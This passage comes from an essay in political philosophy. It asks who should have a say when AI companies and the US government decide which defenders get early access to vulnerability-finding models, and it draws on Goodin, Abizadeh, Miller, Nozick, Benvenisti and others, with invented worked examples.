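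Many philosophers take this conclusion as proof that the principle is wrong. The conclusion is less strange for early access than for most decisions, because nearly everyone depends on Windows, Linux or Android. But even if nearly everyone is included, the allocator still doesn't know how much each person has at stake, and the differences are enormous.

### Limits and compensation

Goodin admits that nobody could organise votes on this scale, and the alternatives in his title are two ways to do without them. One is to limit the power of those who decide, so that they cannot treat people without a vote as they like. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, notes that Goodin suggests doing this partly through international law. The other is to let those with power decide but make them compensate outsiders for the harm they cause.

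Limits on power could not entirely stop an allocator from affecting people abroad, because even if it approves no one, flaws remain in software they use. The limits would have to apply to how the allocator chooses, such as a ban on sorting applicants by nationality.

Compensation requires a baseline for measuring harm. The accountant in La Paz is no worse off under the vendor list than if Anthropic had never built the model, but she is worse off than under the national list. If the only baseline that counts is a world without the model, the allocator owes her nothing. People who install patches late may have a stronger case, since an early fix can leave them worse off for a time.

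Lagerspetz has another objection to treating a worldwide vote as an ideal to approximate. If all of humanity cannot make a decision, it doesn't follow that the next largest group should. Whatever makes a global vote impractical or wrong may also count against leaving the matter to one state. An American official could not argue that the US electorate is the best available stand-in for the world merely because it is large and already organised.

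Lagerspetz also thinks that a demos can be too large. Goodin argued that including unaffected people does no harm, because people with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz imagines 1,000 people with a real stake and a million without one. Even if the million did vote at random, the typical gap between the two sides would be about 1,000 votes, the square root of a million, so the 1,000 people with a stake would lose about one time in six even if they all voted the same way. If just 50.1 per cent of the million leaned against them, they would usually lose. Lagerspetz himself objects that people with nothing at stake do not vote at random, because they have prejudices and mistaken ideas of their interests. In a worldwide vote on early access, people with very little at stake could easily outvote everyone who relied on one country's hospital software.

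### Coercion as the trigger

The stricter all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a decision binds or coerces. Under this principle, a Canadian whose job depends on US interest rates has no claim to vote in the United States, but an immigrant who lives under US law may have one.

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, used a version of it to argue that states may not control their borders unilaterally. He argued that coercion subjects one person to the will of another, even if the coerced person still has plenty of good options. A democrat must therefore hold that state coercion is legitimate only if the people under it can take part, as free equals, in the process that authorises it. Good laws alone do not make coercion legitimate, since an enlightened autocrat might make those. Border controls use force and threats against foreigners as well as citizens,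 so foreigners must help authorise them too.

Abizadeh rejects the objection that foreigners have no say because democracy means self-government by a particular people. He argues that this assumes what it needs to prove, since a people cannot have settled its own membership democratically, and drawing the line between members and foreigners is itself an exercise of power over the foreigners. He concludes that the demos has no boundary in principle. In his view, states may have separate jurisdictions, but they must justify them to everyone, through institutions in which foreigners can take part.

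The political theorist David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that preventing someone from doing something is different from coercing them. Prevention removes an option, which need not undermine a person's autonomy if enough good options remain. In one of Miller's examples, discussed in Abizadeh's *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), Jane tells Peter that she will not go with him if he chooses a certain Thai restaurant. She makes that option less attractive but does not coerce him.

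Abizadeh changes the threat so that Jane says she will kill or imprison Peter if he goes to that restaurant. She then coerces him, however many other restaurants there are. Abizadeh adds that a law against murder is only preventive, so exempting preventive laws from democratic approval would exempt a large part of the criminal code. His argument is the stronger one wherever somebody threatens force.

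Early access seldom involves such threats. When Anthropic turns down an applicant in Nairobi, it leaves them free to go elsewhere, as Jane does in Miller's version. The June directive comes closer to Abizadeh's cases, because the US government used the force of law to keep foreign nationals from a model that some of them had been using. They might have a claim under his test. The phone owner in Kano would not, because nobody used or threatened force against her. The test might therefore give a say to engineers whom an order shuts out, but not to the far larger number of people who bear the risk.

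Goodin has argued that the all-subjected principle also reaches nearly everyone, since states now outlaw terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they occur. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, replies that a remote chance of an American prosecution does not shape anyone's life the way living under a government does. If a state's laws reach too far, he thinks it should narrow them and leave its electorate as it is. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best account of subjection has serious difficulties, and suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected.

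### Keeping the vote within the state

Song and Miller defend bounded democracy, in which the demos is normally the citizenry of a state. Song argues that democracy requires political equality, which means equal rights and a real opportunity to use them. States are the main institutions that protect those rights. States also support the solidarity that makes people willing to listen to opponents and pay for the welfare of strangers, and they make it clear to whom representatives answer.

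She raises two problems for any demos that follows the effects of decisions. A worldwide demos would be too large for much solidarity or equal influence. A demos that changed with every decision would be too unstable, and people would spend most of their time arguing about who should vote. OpenAI reviews applications to Daybreak one at a time, and nobody could assemble a new electorate for each. But the second problem shrinks if people have a say over the rules for choosing recipients, because those rules affect much the same people from one month to the next.

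Miller argues that having an interest in a decision does not by itself give someone a right to take part in it. Job candidates have a great deal at stake in an appointment and can demand that the selection committee consider them fairly, but nobody thinks they should sit on the committee. In general, he argues, people whose interests are at stake can claim due consideration and sometimes consultation, but they can claim a place among those who decide only in a narrow range of cases.

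His example fits the firms that lobbied Anthropic better than it fits the people who depend on their software. A patient in Lyon, who is not a candidate for early access, is more like someone who will be affected by who gets the job, so it is much less odd to ask for her view.

The case for bounded democracy also leaves a gap, because its good reasons for not letting Kenyans vote in American elections do not show that American officials may decide matters for Kenyans. Miller's framework can address this complaint. He distinguishes three parts of a decision: who takes part in it, which people and places it applies to, and which issues it covers. He argues that a mismatch between them can call for changing any of the three. If a decision about early access reaches far beyond the United States, the remedy might be to narrow its reach or move it to an international body. He adds that rules which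 states negotiate with each other can be legitimate without direct democratic control.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, rather than equal for everyone in the demos. A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to how well their life goes, so strong feelings or large sums of money don't create one by themselves. On this view, equal votes are right for national elections, where citizens' stakes are roughly equal, but someone with no stake in a decision should have no formal power over it.

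They give three reasons why people with more at stake should have more say. Equal votes can show little respect for people with a lot to lose, because those with little to lose can outvote them. People also have more control over their own lives if they have more power over the matters that concern them most. The third reason is a theorem about voting.

Let I(x) be how well a person fares under option x. Let f be an increasing function that counts a gain for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. In a choice between x and y, give each person this many votes:

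votes = |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, each supporter of x adds the amount by which x is better for that person, and each supporter of y subtracts the amount by which x is worse. The margin is therefore:

margin for x = sum over everyone of [f(I(x)) − f(I(y))]

Option x wins exactly when it has the higher total, so the weighted vote picks the option with the greater social benefit, as f measures it.

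This version avoids the circularity that arose with the three lists, because a person's stake depends on which two options are being compared, not on which one wins. Only the phone owner in Kano has a stake in the choice between the vendor list and the popularity list, because the clerk's program gets the same attention under both. The clerk and the accountant have a stake in the choice between the vendor list and the national list. Somebody still has to decide which lists to compare, and an allocator that never considered the national list would never discover the accountant's stake.

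The theorem is also less useful than it looks, because it requires knowing every stake before the vote. Anyone who knew that could add up the benefits and skip the vote. Lagerspetz objects that political disputes are largely about what people's interests are and how much a decision affects them, so a method that needs those answers in advance assumes that most of politics is already settled. He also notes that local elections in Sweden and Finland once gave people between 1 and 100 votes according to the tax they paid, and that defenders of such systems said the rich had more at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's definition rules out measuring stakes by tax paid, but whoever measured stakes in early access would still have great power, and the obvious candidates are the allocators.

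### What is wrong with being left out

Miklósi's *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012) argues that supporters of the principle have not made clear what wrong people suffer when a decision affects them and they have no part in it. It also argues that where such cases do seem wrong, inequality can fully explain why.

To separate the two explanations, suppose ten countries had equally capable models, each chose its own recipients, and each choice affected people in the other nine. Everyone would be excluded from nine decisions that affected them, but no country would have more power than another. If that seems acceptable, the problem with the actual situation is that a few American decision-makers have so much more power than anyone else, and the remedy might be to give more countries the capability rather than give more people a vote. If it still seems wrong, exclusion matters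 in its own right. Many people would probably object to the imagined world much less than to the actual one, which supports Miklósi, although a hospital patient harmed by a foreign decision might find little comfort in countries having equal power.

Gray's chapter in the 2024 collection takes a related view. As Fung and Gray summarise it, people should have a say because someone has power over them, rather than because a particular decision affects them, since the relationship between the parties makes harmful decisions possible. This also avoids the circularity, since the power exists before anyone uses it. Anthropic can withdraw a recipient's access at its sole discretion, so a foreign grid operator depends on the company's goodwill even when nothing changes. This test is harder to apply to the grid operator's customers, who depend on Anthropic indirectly and, in most cases, don't know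 it.

In the chapter *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren argues that the interests that count are people's essential interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives. The more a decision affects these interests, the stronger the claim to a say. Food, shelter and security count, but missing a new film because the cinema is full does not. To the charge that the all-affected principle gives everyone a vote on everything, Warren replies that many effects create no claim, that claims vary in strength, and that people can also have influence through public argument, legal standing or groups that speak for them.

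He criticises the all-subjected principle for treating the state as the only power that democrats need to worry about. That criticism has some force here, since a company chose the first recipients in April. Goodin's own chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, goes further and argues that living near each other was only a proxy for what justifies voting together. Neighbours used to deal mostly with each other, but a clinic in Accra may now depend more on programmers in Seattle than on the next town.

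In the same collection, Valentini, Stilz and Williams argue against making the principle the foundation of democracy. Fung and Gray reply that people who reject it as a foundation can still use it to find and reduce injustice in a world where unaccountable power already exists. An allocator needs only this more modest use, because it can ask whom its choice of recipients could hurt without knowing why democracy is justified.

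### Votes for people who carry most of the exposure

In the invented example of 100 million devices, people abroad had 80 per cent of the devices but 94 per cent of the exposure, because they installed the patch more slowly. If each device belongs to one person, the tests divide the votes as follows.

| Test | Share of votes held abroad |
|---|---|
| Everyone possibly affected, with equal votes | 80% |
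| Votes in proportion to exposure | 94% |
| People whom the state coerces | None for ordinary users |
| Citizens of the allocator's state | None |

Suppose the allocator has to choose between looking for more flaws and helping people abroad install patches faster, and everyone at home wants it to look for more flaws. If everyone has one vote, the side that wants help with patches wins with the support of more than 62.5 per cent of people abroad. If votes are weighted by exposure, so that each person abroad gets four votes and each person at home gets one, that side needs only about 53 per cent. If only people at home can vote, it loses even if everyone abroad supports it. Having a vote therefore matters much more to people abroad than having extra votes.

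Exposure is also a poor measure of stakes in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's sense, because a stake is the difference between two options. Suppose the choice is whether to look for a flaw at all, and that without early access nobody would release a patch for a year. Finding the flaw now saves the average device at home about 351 days of exposure and the average device abroad about 307, since people abroad take longer to install the patch. People abroad then get about 78 per cent of the total benefit, slightly less than their share of devices. If the choice is only whether to speed up patching abroad, they get nearly all the direct benefit. The 94 per cent figure matches neither share, so an allocator that wanted to weight votes by stakes would have to recalculate the shares for each choice.

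### Disagreements about facts and about values

If we knew exactly who would suffer which attacks under every possible list, we could settle some of these disputes. We could tell whether the accountant in La Paz has more at stake than the clerk in Lagos, and whether people who patch slowly gain or lose when flaws are discovered early.

Other factual disputes concern how people behave. Goodin assumes that the votes of people with nothing at stake cancel out. Miller warns that adding a minority to an electorate may not change the result, and could even make the majority more hostile to the minority. Song expects solidarity to weaken as a demos grows, and notes that turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta. She also discusses Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, who cites statistical studies to argue that size matters little for establishing democracy. She replies that some of those studies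 use a low standard for democracy. One index rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before women there could vote nationally. Better data would help with this dispute only after the two sides agreed on what counts as a democracy.

Goodin and Miller disagree about whether having an interest at stake entitles a person to take part in a decision or only to fair consideration. Records of attacks cannot settle that question. Nor can they settle whether force needs a special justification, as Abizadeh claims, or whether power should be equal or proportional. These are disagreements about values, so an allocator that presents its answers as technical findings is making a moral choice without defending it.

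It can still act before philosophers agree, because several of them accept that people can have a claim to something less than a vote. Miller allows for due consideration and sometimes consultation. Warren looks to forms of influence other than voting. Lagerspetz rejects the principle as a way to draw the boundaries of a demos, but keeps a weaker version in which a significant effect on someone's life normally gives them a right to a hearing. Depending on the case, that could include information, a chance to respond, an appeal or a demand that the decision-maker reconsider.

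These views support a test that an allocator could use. A person abroad has a claim to a hearing if the choice between the available lists, or between the rules for drawing them up, could make a significant difference to an essential interest such as medical care, clean water or a livelihood. A larger difference makes the claim stronger. "Available" must include lists that the allocator could adopt but has not thought of, because otherwise the allocator could deny people a hearing by ignoring them. The accountant in La Paz passes this test if an attack on her tax program could ruin her business, even if the allocator adopts the vendor list and nothing in her life changes.

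## Applying the test to a choice of defenders

Anthropic could agree that the accountant in La Paz has a lot at stake and still deny that it owes her a hearing. It might say that the model is its property, and that declining to help her is different from harming or threatening her. It could add that criminals and hostile governments also have something at stake in who gets the model, but nobody wants to consult them.

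### The model as private property

The best-known counterexamples to the view that people should have a say in whatever affects them come from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In one, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks all five should vote on whom she marries. In another, you lend your bus to some people for a year while you are abroad. They come to rely on it, and when you return they demand a say in what happens to it. Nozick thinks this demand has no merit, even if they kept the bus in good repair. He concludes that people have no right to a say in a decision that somebody else has the right to make, however much it affects them.

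These examples show that having a lot at stake is not enough to earn someone a vote. But the first is persuasive because choosing one's own spouse is especially important, and controlling a model does not matter to anyone in that way. The bus example is closer, and it fits a bank that built its security testing around Mythos Preview and then lost access, if the bank knew that Anthropic could withdraw it. The comparison fits the bank's customers less well, because they never agreed to any terms and their need for protection comes from attackers rather than from a past favour by Anthropic.

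Suppose instead that a valley is about to flood and your bus is the only way out. You have 50 seats, and 400 people are waiting. It is still your bus, and it would be silly to hold an election to decide who gets the seats. But if you filled them with your friends and refused to explain, the people you left behind would have a serious complaint.

Nozick's own theory limits property rights, but the limit doesn't apply here. He holds that nobody can gain full ownership of a thing if that leaves others worse off because they can no longer use it. Someone who takes the only water hole in a desert therefore cannot charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it, because the chemicals are as plentiful as before. A model is more like the drug, because AI companies train models largely on public text and code, which remain available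 to everyone else. On this theory Anthropic may refuse anyone it likes, and so may the owner of the bus, which many people will count against the theory.

Even so, Nozick does not deny that someone with the right to make a decision should consider how it affects others. Valentini develops this point in *Who Should Decide?* by distinguishing who should make a decision from how they should make it. The woman alone decides whom to marry, but she should consider the feelings of the men she turns down. Anthropic's ownership might therefore justify rejecting a demand for a vote on its list without justifying a failure to consider the software that Bolivians use.

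Private bodies may owe people more than consideration. In *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, Saunders-Hastings and Reich discuss an AIDS programme that the Gates Foundation launched in Botswana in 2000. Deaths from AIDS had fallen significantly by 2005, but maternal and child deaths rose, and critics feared that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from ordinary care. They also complained that the foundation had shut elected officials out of its decisions.

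Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that if international institutions gave people in Botswana a fair say over the rules for private bodies, the foundation might be free to act as it liked within those rules. Because no such institutions exist, part of the duty to include people falls to the foundation. They add that it is especially disrespectful to exclude people from a decision while claiming to act for their benefit.

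Both arguments bear on Anthropic. No international body regulates early access, and the company has defended its choices by the number of people they protect. In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had picked about 200 by then. These facts make it hard to call the choice a private matter. The argument about disrespect is weaker here than in Botswana, because Anthropic does not tell a patient in Lyon what is good for her. Saunders-Hastings and Reich also say that this argument leaves donors wide discretion over whether and where to give, and choosing recipients is deciding where to give. The case for including people abroad therefore rests mainly on the missing institutions.

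Owning a machine does not make its effects private either. Fung and Gray describe a novel, Neal Stephenson's *Termination Shock*, in which a Texas billionaire cools the earth by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from a gun he owns. Storms get worse in some countries, and he could not justify this to the people there by saying that the gun is his. But he has changed their weather, whereas Anthropic can reply that it has changed nothing for the accountant in La Paz and has only declined to help.

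### Two baselines for harm

Whether that reply works depends on what we compare her situation with. Nozick faces the same difficulty with property. He says an owner must leave others no worse off than they would otherwise be, but he admits that it is hard to say what "otherwise" means and leaves the question open.

Suppose 1,000 Bolivian businesses use the accountant's tax program. Attackers searching it for flaws by hand carry out one serious attack a month. With a model like Mythos, they carry out ten a month, or three if the program's maker has already used early access to repair it. They get such a model after nine months, the middle of the range Anthropic predicted in June. The other figures are invented.

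| Situation | Serious attacks in two years |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds such a model | 24 |
| Rivals build one and Anthropic does not | 159 |
| Anthropic builds one first and refuses the program's maker | 159 |
| The same, but the launch makes rivals three months faster | 186 |
| Anthropic builds one first and gives the maker access | 54 |

If the baseline is a world without such models, the businesses are much worse off once attackers have one. But the attackers and whoever supplied them are to blame for that, and Anthropic's refusal adds nothing to the harm. If the baseline is a world in which attackers will soon have a model anyway, the refusal leaves the businesses at that baseline, with 159 attacks. So the objection is right that the refusal alone does not harm them on either baseline.

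The second baseline does show how much they lose because of the refusal. Early access would have prevented 105 attacks, but at most 24 if attackers had never got such a model. Many people think that anyone who can prevent a serious injury without giving up much ought to do so, or at least have a good reason not to. Anthropic may well have a good reason, because some applicants would misuse the model and its staff can vet only a limited number. But it can't judge whether that reason is good enough without finding out what the people who depend on each applicant stand to lose.

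Building the model changes what its maker owes, partly because the maker now has something to share. The maker owes more if its work also made the danger arrive sooner. In the example, a launch that speeds up rivals by three months leads to 27 extra attacks, and the maker has contributed to those. A drug researcher whose announcement helped others spread the disease would likewise have done more than decline to sell the cure.

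It is uncertain whether the launch of Mythos Preview had this effect. Anthropic described the model as continuing a long-term trend, and warned that other companies could release similar ones without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, attackers would have caught up at about the same time anyway. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 provides some evidence for this, because weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, according to Anthropic. But Anthropic had called those flaws minor and previously known, so the test is weak evidence of how soon attackers will match Mythos. Every company in a race can also say that its rivals would have got there without it, and if they all say so, none of them takes responsibility for the speed of the race.

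Nozick also thinks the passage of time might justify limiting a discoverer's rights. Someone who finds a new medicine in a remote place takes nothing from others at first, because nobody else would have found it, but it later becomes more likely that somebody would have. Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within a year. Nozick also thinks that people who invent something independently should be free to use it. On his view, Anthropic would never have to hand over its own model, but it would have no right to stop a company in São Paulo from building a similar one.

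### Refusals and government orders

A refusal by Anthropic coerces nobody, so people who think that only coercion creates a claim to a say would conclude that nobody has one here. Valentini asks why coercion should be special. She argues that coercion bends a person's will, while other decisions reduce a person's options, sometimes dramatically, and that both can damage autonomy. She thinks that political decisions should nearly always take affected interests into account, but that neither coercion nor being affected creates a general right to take part.

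Unlike a refusal, the June directive overrode a willing supplier and willing users. It gave orders only to Anthropic, but its purpose was to keep the models from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the controls could also apply when another company's foreign employees or contractors used such a model indirectly, for example through an internal tool that passed on their requests.

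Saunders-Hastings and Reich think it would be outrageous for the US government to block the Gates Foundation's AIDS work in Botswana, because the country's elected officials had accepted its terms. The same reasoning counts against cutting off the EU agency ENISA from AI tools that find software flaws. But these tools, unlike AIDS clinics, could also be used to break into a power station. Governments often restrict weapons sales to foreign buyers, and few people think the buyers should vote on the restrictions.

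The foreign users could more reasonably ask for an explanation and a way to contest the order. Anthropic reported that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. If the company that received the order had to guess at the reason, its users abroad had little chance of responding to it.

Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States had a stronger claim. They lived under US law, so even the all-subjected principle seems to include them, and the order singled them out by nationality. Valentini suggests another ground for complaint. As an Italian living in Britain, she minded having no vote in the Brexit referendum more than having none in the 2016 US presidential election, although she thought the election had greater consequences. EU citizens had moved to Britain on the understanding that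 their rights there were secure, and the referendum threatened to change those terms without giving them a say.

An engineer who moved to San Francisco to work on a model and then lost permission to use it could make much the same complaint. The government could reply that export rules on foreign employees existed long before June, just as Britain always had the right to leave the EU. Valentini accepts that people can dispute whether the terms really changed. An outsider who never had access cannot make this complaint and has to base her case on what she stands to lose.

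### Hostile governments and criminals

A ransomware gang has a lot at stake in whether hospitals repair their software, but an allocator need not count the gang's income from crime among its members' essential interests, even if it is their livelihood. Their interest in the hospitals that treat them still counts like anyone else's. In Valentini's example, someone insists on entering her flat, and she may keep him out, or have the police do it, without letting him take part in the decision. Nozick similarly argues that a prohibition with an independent reason behind it is not unfair merely because it falls harder on some people than on others, as a law against theft does.

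People can also be owed consideration without being entitled to use the model or see unpatched flaws. A nurse in Chengdu needs hospital software that works, but has no use for a tool that writes exploits. Anthropic might turn down her hospital group for fear that Chinese intelligence would obtain the model. Her interests would still count in favour of protecting the hospital in a safer way, such as asking an existing recipient to examine the foreign software the hospital runs.

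The patient is a separate party from her government, which she had no real say in choosing. The government's hostility can be a good reason to deny it the tool, but doesn't make her medical care matter less. An allocator also can't rely on that government to speak for her, since its officials may care more about getting the tool than about her hospital.

The two are harder to separate in practice. Suppose Anthropic offered a Chinese router maker only finished patches, as it has offered business customers since August. The maker could not use the model against anyone else, but it would have to report the flaws in its routers to a Chinese ministry, and officials could exploit them before owners installed the patches. That is a genuine security reason for withholding even patches, though most of the danger falls on the routers' owners, who are also the people the patches would help.

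Nozick asks, but does not answer, what we should think of a rule that has a good independent justification but survives because it benefits some people more than others. This question bears on Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies. Anthropic cited both security and the strategic interests of the US and its allies as reasons for the ban, and the second reason would remain if the security risk disappeared. To find out which matters more, we could look at a case where only the strategic reason applies, such as a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that wants a purely defensive service from which nothing useful could leak. If Anthropic still refused, security would not explain the refusal.

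Counting the nurse's interests does not guarantee that she gets what she needs. An allocator might find that the risk to hospitals elsewhere outweighs the benefit to hers. It would then have a reason to offer her, even if she rejected it.

### Modest criteria and political questions

There is a good argument that a company can't stay out of politics even by adopting a modest criterion, such as giving access first to credible defenders. An American company may think the credible defenders are the firms that protect systems Americans use, while someone in a smaller country may think they are the national cybersecurity agency.

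More ambitious criteria are even harder to apply. A company that wanted to protect democracies would have to decide which states were democratic enough, which side to support when two groups claimed to be the government, and when an ally had stopped being a democracy. Even under a rule of doing no harm, someone has to decide what counts as harm. According to this argument, no private firm has the right to settle such questions, so an accountable public body should set the criteria.

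The argument is convincing about the criteria. Even Anthropic's headcount criterion, which looks technical, favours global suppliers over one small country's hospitals. A lottery would not avoid the problem, because someone would still have to decide who could enter.

A firm may still be entitled to settle these questions in some cases. Once Anthropic had Mythos Preview, every option was political, including releasing the model to everyone and keeping it from everyone. A doctor who reaches an accident before the ambulance has to decide whom to treat first. We accept her right to do so even though triage raises moral questions, but we expect her to hand over when the ambulance arrives. Anthropic has less of an excuse than the doctor for deciding alone, because it could have started discussing criteria with others while it was still developing the model. Its excuse also weakens with every month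 it keeps the decision to itself.

An American public body would not solve the problem for people abroad either. A US regulator would answer to American voters and would have no more of a mandate from Bolivians than Anthropic has. The June directive came from a public authority, and it excluded people by nationality. The argument is a reason for Americans to move decisions from companies to public bodies, but for people abroad it is a reason to require any allocator, public or private, to state its contested criteria and let people who don't share its assumptions challenge them.

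### From consideration to a veto

Giving people a say can mean anything from studying how a decision would affect them to letting them vote on it, and some forms require far more of an allocator than others. The table also includes a veto and compensation, which people abroad might claim.

| Entitlement | What the allocator would have to do |
|---|---|
| Consideration | Find out who abroad depends on which software, and compare possible lists with them in mind |
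| Reasons | Publish its criteria and explain how they led to its choice |
| A hearing | Take objections from people abroad or their representatives, answer them, and be willing to change its mind |
| A vote | Share the decision with people abroad and accept the result |
| A veto | Drop any list that one of the parties rejects |
| Compensation | Make up for harm that its choice causes |

Consideration is compatible even with Nozick's view of property, but it requires someone to look for important software whose makers never applied, such as the Bolivian tax program. Consideration alone also gives people abroad no way to tell whether the allocator has looked.

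If an allocator publishes its reasons, people abroad can check its choice. It can't publish all of them immediately, because a full explanation might point attackers to unpatched flaws. It could publish a cryptographic hash of its full reasons when it makes the choice and release the text later, as Anthropic planned to do with the flaws. The US government learns far more than anyone abroad. When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government access to important new models before release, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and threat reports before publication. The announcement included no similar promises to other governments.

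A hearing adds a chance to correct mistakes the allocator can't see. For example, it may never have heard of the system that runs a country's hospitals. If hundreds of thousands of organisations need access, nobody can hold a hearing on each, but a hearing on the rules for choosing them is more realistic. The objections about property, harm, coercion and hostile states don't rule out a claim to such a hearing by someone whose essential interests are at stake.

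Giving people abroad a vote is much harder to justify. Goodin notes that equal votes work in general elections because representatives deal with many issues, and people's stakes roughly balance out across them. A body with a single task, such as a water board, lacks that balance, so it might have to weight votes by stakes, which would give people a motive to exaggerate theirs. A body that decided only about early access would have the same problem. Goodin would prefer a new tier of government for all matters that cross borders, but no allocator could set one up alone. A smaller step would be to give people abroad some seats on the body that sets the rules, much as Saunders-Hastings and Reich suggest community representation on the boards of foundations.

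Giving every government a veto would probably prevent any allocation. If each of 190 governments independently had a 2 per cent chance of rejecting a list of defenders, the list would pass only about 2 per cent of the time. A government that planned attacks would have a strong reason to reject every list, because defenders would then get no head start.

Compensation is a different kind of entitlement because it gives people no part in the decision. Nozick allows someone to acquire property in a way that would otherwise leave others worse off, provided he compensates them. In the Bolivian example, an allocator whose launch made rivals faster would owe compensation for 27 of the 186 attacks, but no victim could prove that hers was one of the 27. If the losses were equal, paying every victim about 15 per cent of her loss would add up to the amount owed. Using the same money to repair the tax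 program before attackers got their model might be better for the businesses, because it could prevent some of the attacks.

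## Seeking authority from states

Even if an allocator hears every objection from abroad, it is still deciding for people who never authorised it. Governments are an obvious source of that authority because they already speak for their populations on trade, war and public health. An American allocator could rely on the elected government of the United States, make deals with other governments one at a time, or follow rules that many governments had agreed on.

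### The mandate of one democracy

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than private companies alone, should set the rules for the most capable models, because democracies can hold decision-makers accountable and correct mistakes through representative government. The company considers the United States "particularly well positioned" to help shape global governance because the federal government has classified intelligence, expertise in cybersecurity and weapons, and the ability to coordinate with partners abroad.

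In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* extended this case to software flaws. It describes a "defender's window" in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wants governments to set security requirements for AI companies and their users, and to help defenders get advanced AI.

This is a good argument against letting OpenAI decide alone, but a much weaker one for letting American officials decide for people elsewhere. Intelligence and expertise would help those officials decide well but would not give them the right to decide. OpenAI does not claim that American voters can authorise decisions for foreigners, and in its June proposal it asks democratic nations to develop compatible safety frameworks. But its main reason for trusting elected governments applies only to people who can vote them out. The subtitle of Lehane's *Special Edition*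 (2026), a November essay by the company's head of global affairs, calls for an AI agenda "built of, by, and for the American people".

The June proposal would also leave deployment decisions to developers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. Developers would presumably decide who gets a model early, so the elected government's mandate would cover the testing but not the choice of recipients.

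Even Americans may have less control than OpenAI's argument suggests. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials make the important decisions in private, without political accountability. She cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation of AI.

Even if American democracy worked perfectly, its elections could not authorise anyone to decide for a patient in Nairobi, because voters can only hand over powers they have. The members of a tennis club can elect a treasurer to spend the club's money, but not the neighbours'. Americans have no right to decide how Kenyan hospitals protect themselves, so they cannot give that right to a president.

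Elected governments also rule over many people who cannot vote, including children, tourists and foreign residents, but those people have safeguards that the patient in Nairobi typically lacks. They live under the government's protection and can usually go to its courts, and children have parents who vote.

The patient also has no way to punish American officials for neglecting her. If one list of recipients would prevent ten serious attacks in the United States and none abroad, and another would prevent nine in the United States and 200 abroad, an official who cared only about re-election would choose the first. Many American voters do care about foreigners and might object, but the patient would then depend on their generosity.

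The US government has authority over Anthropic and OpenAI, and a duty to protect Americans. But a government can have the right to give a company an order without having authority over the foreigners the order affects. It may still owe those foreigners something.

### Governments as trustees

International law has dealt with similar cases. In the 1950s France planned to divert water from Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees, which feeds a river that flows into Spain. Spain argued that France needed its agreement. An arbitration tribunal decided in 1957 that France could go ahead without it, but had to consult Spain in good faith and give reasonable weight to its interests.

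The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti defends a much broader duty of this kind in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). People used to think of a sovereign state as a large estate, cut off from others by rivers or deserts. He thinks it is now more like a small flat in a crowded building, where what one household does affects the others. He concludes that governments are trustees for humanity as well as for their own citizens.

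He summarises his reasons in *AJIL Symposium* (Benvenisti, 2013). Self-determination is supposed to let people control their own lives, but it fails to do so if foreign governments shape those lives and only those governments' citizens can influence their decisions. Governments must also recognise that all people have equal moral worth, so they need to justify treating foreigners differently. Finally, the earth belongs to everyone, so each state owes the others an explanation for keeping part of it for itself.

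The duties that follow are deliberately modest. A government must take foreigners' interests into account, give them a voice in decisions that affect them, and accommodate them when it can do so without sacrifice. In a catastrophe, it might have to make some sacrifice. It may still put its own citizens first. These duties hold even if other governments don't do the same, although that can affect a government's final decision.

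Under Benvenisti's view, the US government would have had to handle the June directive differently, though the result might have been the same. Before cutting off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, officials would have had to consider what the agency would lose and let it respond. They would also have had to exempt it if doing so would not have harmed the United States. But officials could nearly always say that foreign access carries some risk, which would remove their duty to accommodate ENISA but not their duty to hear it.

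Trusteeship has a deeper limit as a source of authority, because it concerns how a government should use power it already has and does not show that foreigners gave it that power. Someone who manages a child's inheritance is appointed by a will or a court, and nobody has appointed the United States to look after Bolivians. Benvenisti knows that empires used talk of humanity to excuse colonial rule, but he replies that his version only restrains powerful states, because it brings foreigners into their decisions and gives no state a right to intervene abroad. If so, it cannot also give a state a mandate to decide for foreigners.

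The theory also concerns governments, so it would apply to Anthropic's choice of partners in April only if the US government had a duty to regulate that choice on foreigners' behalf.

The idea has gained some legal support since 2013. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 opinion on climate change, and Benvenisti's *Trustees of Humanity* (2026) argues that the opinion supports his theory in several respects. The opinion is advisory, though, and the court used the phrase when discussing fairness between generations.

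### Access by bilateral deal

Foreign governments have no vote in American elections, but they can negotiate for access. ENISA's experience shows how much negotiation can achieve. Anthropic named no European organisations among its launch partners in April, although Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, received Mythos Preview that month. By early June Anthropic had offered the EU access after talks, according to Chatham House, and OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access. The order of 12 June then cut off ENISA's access.

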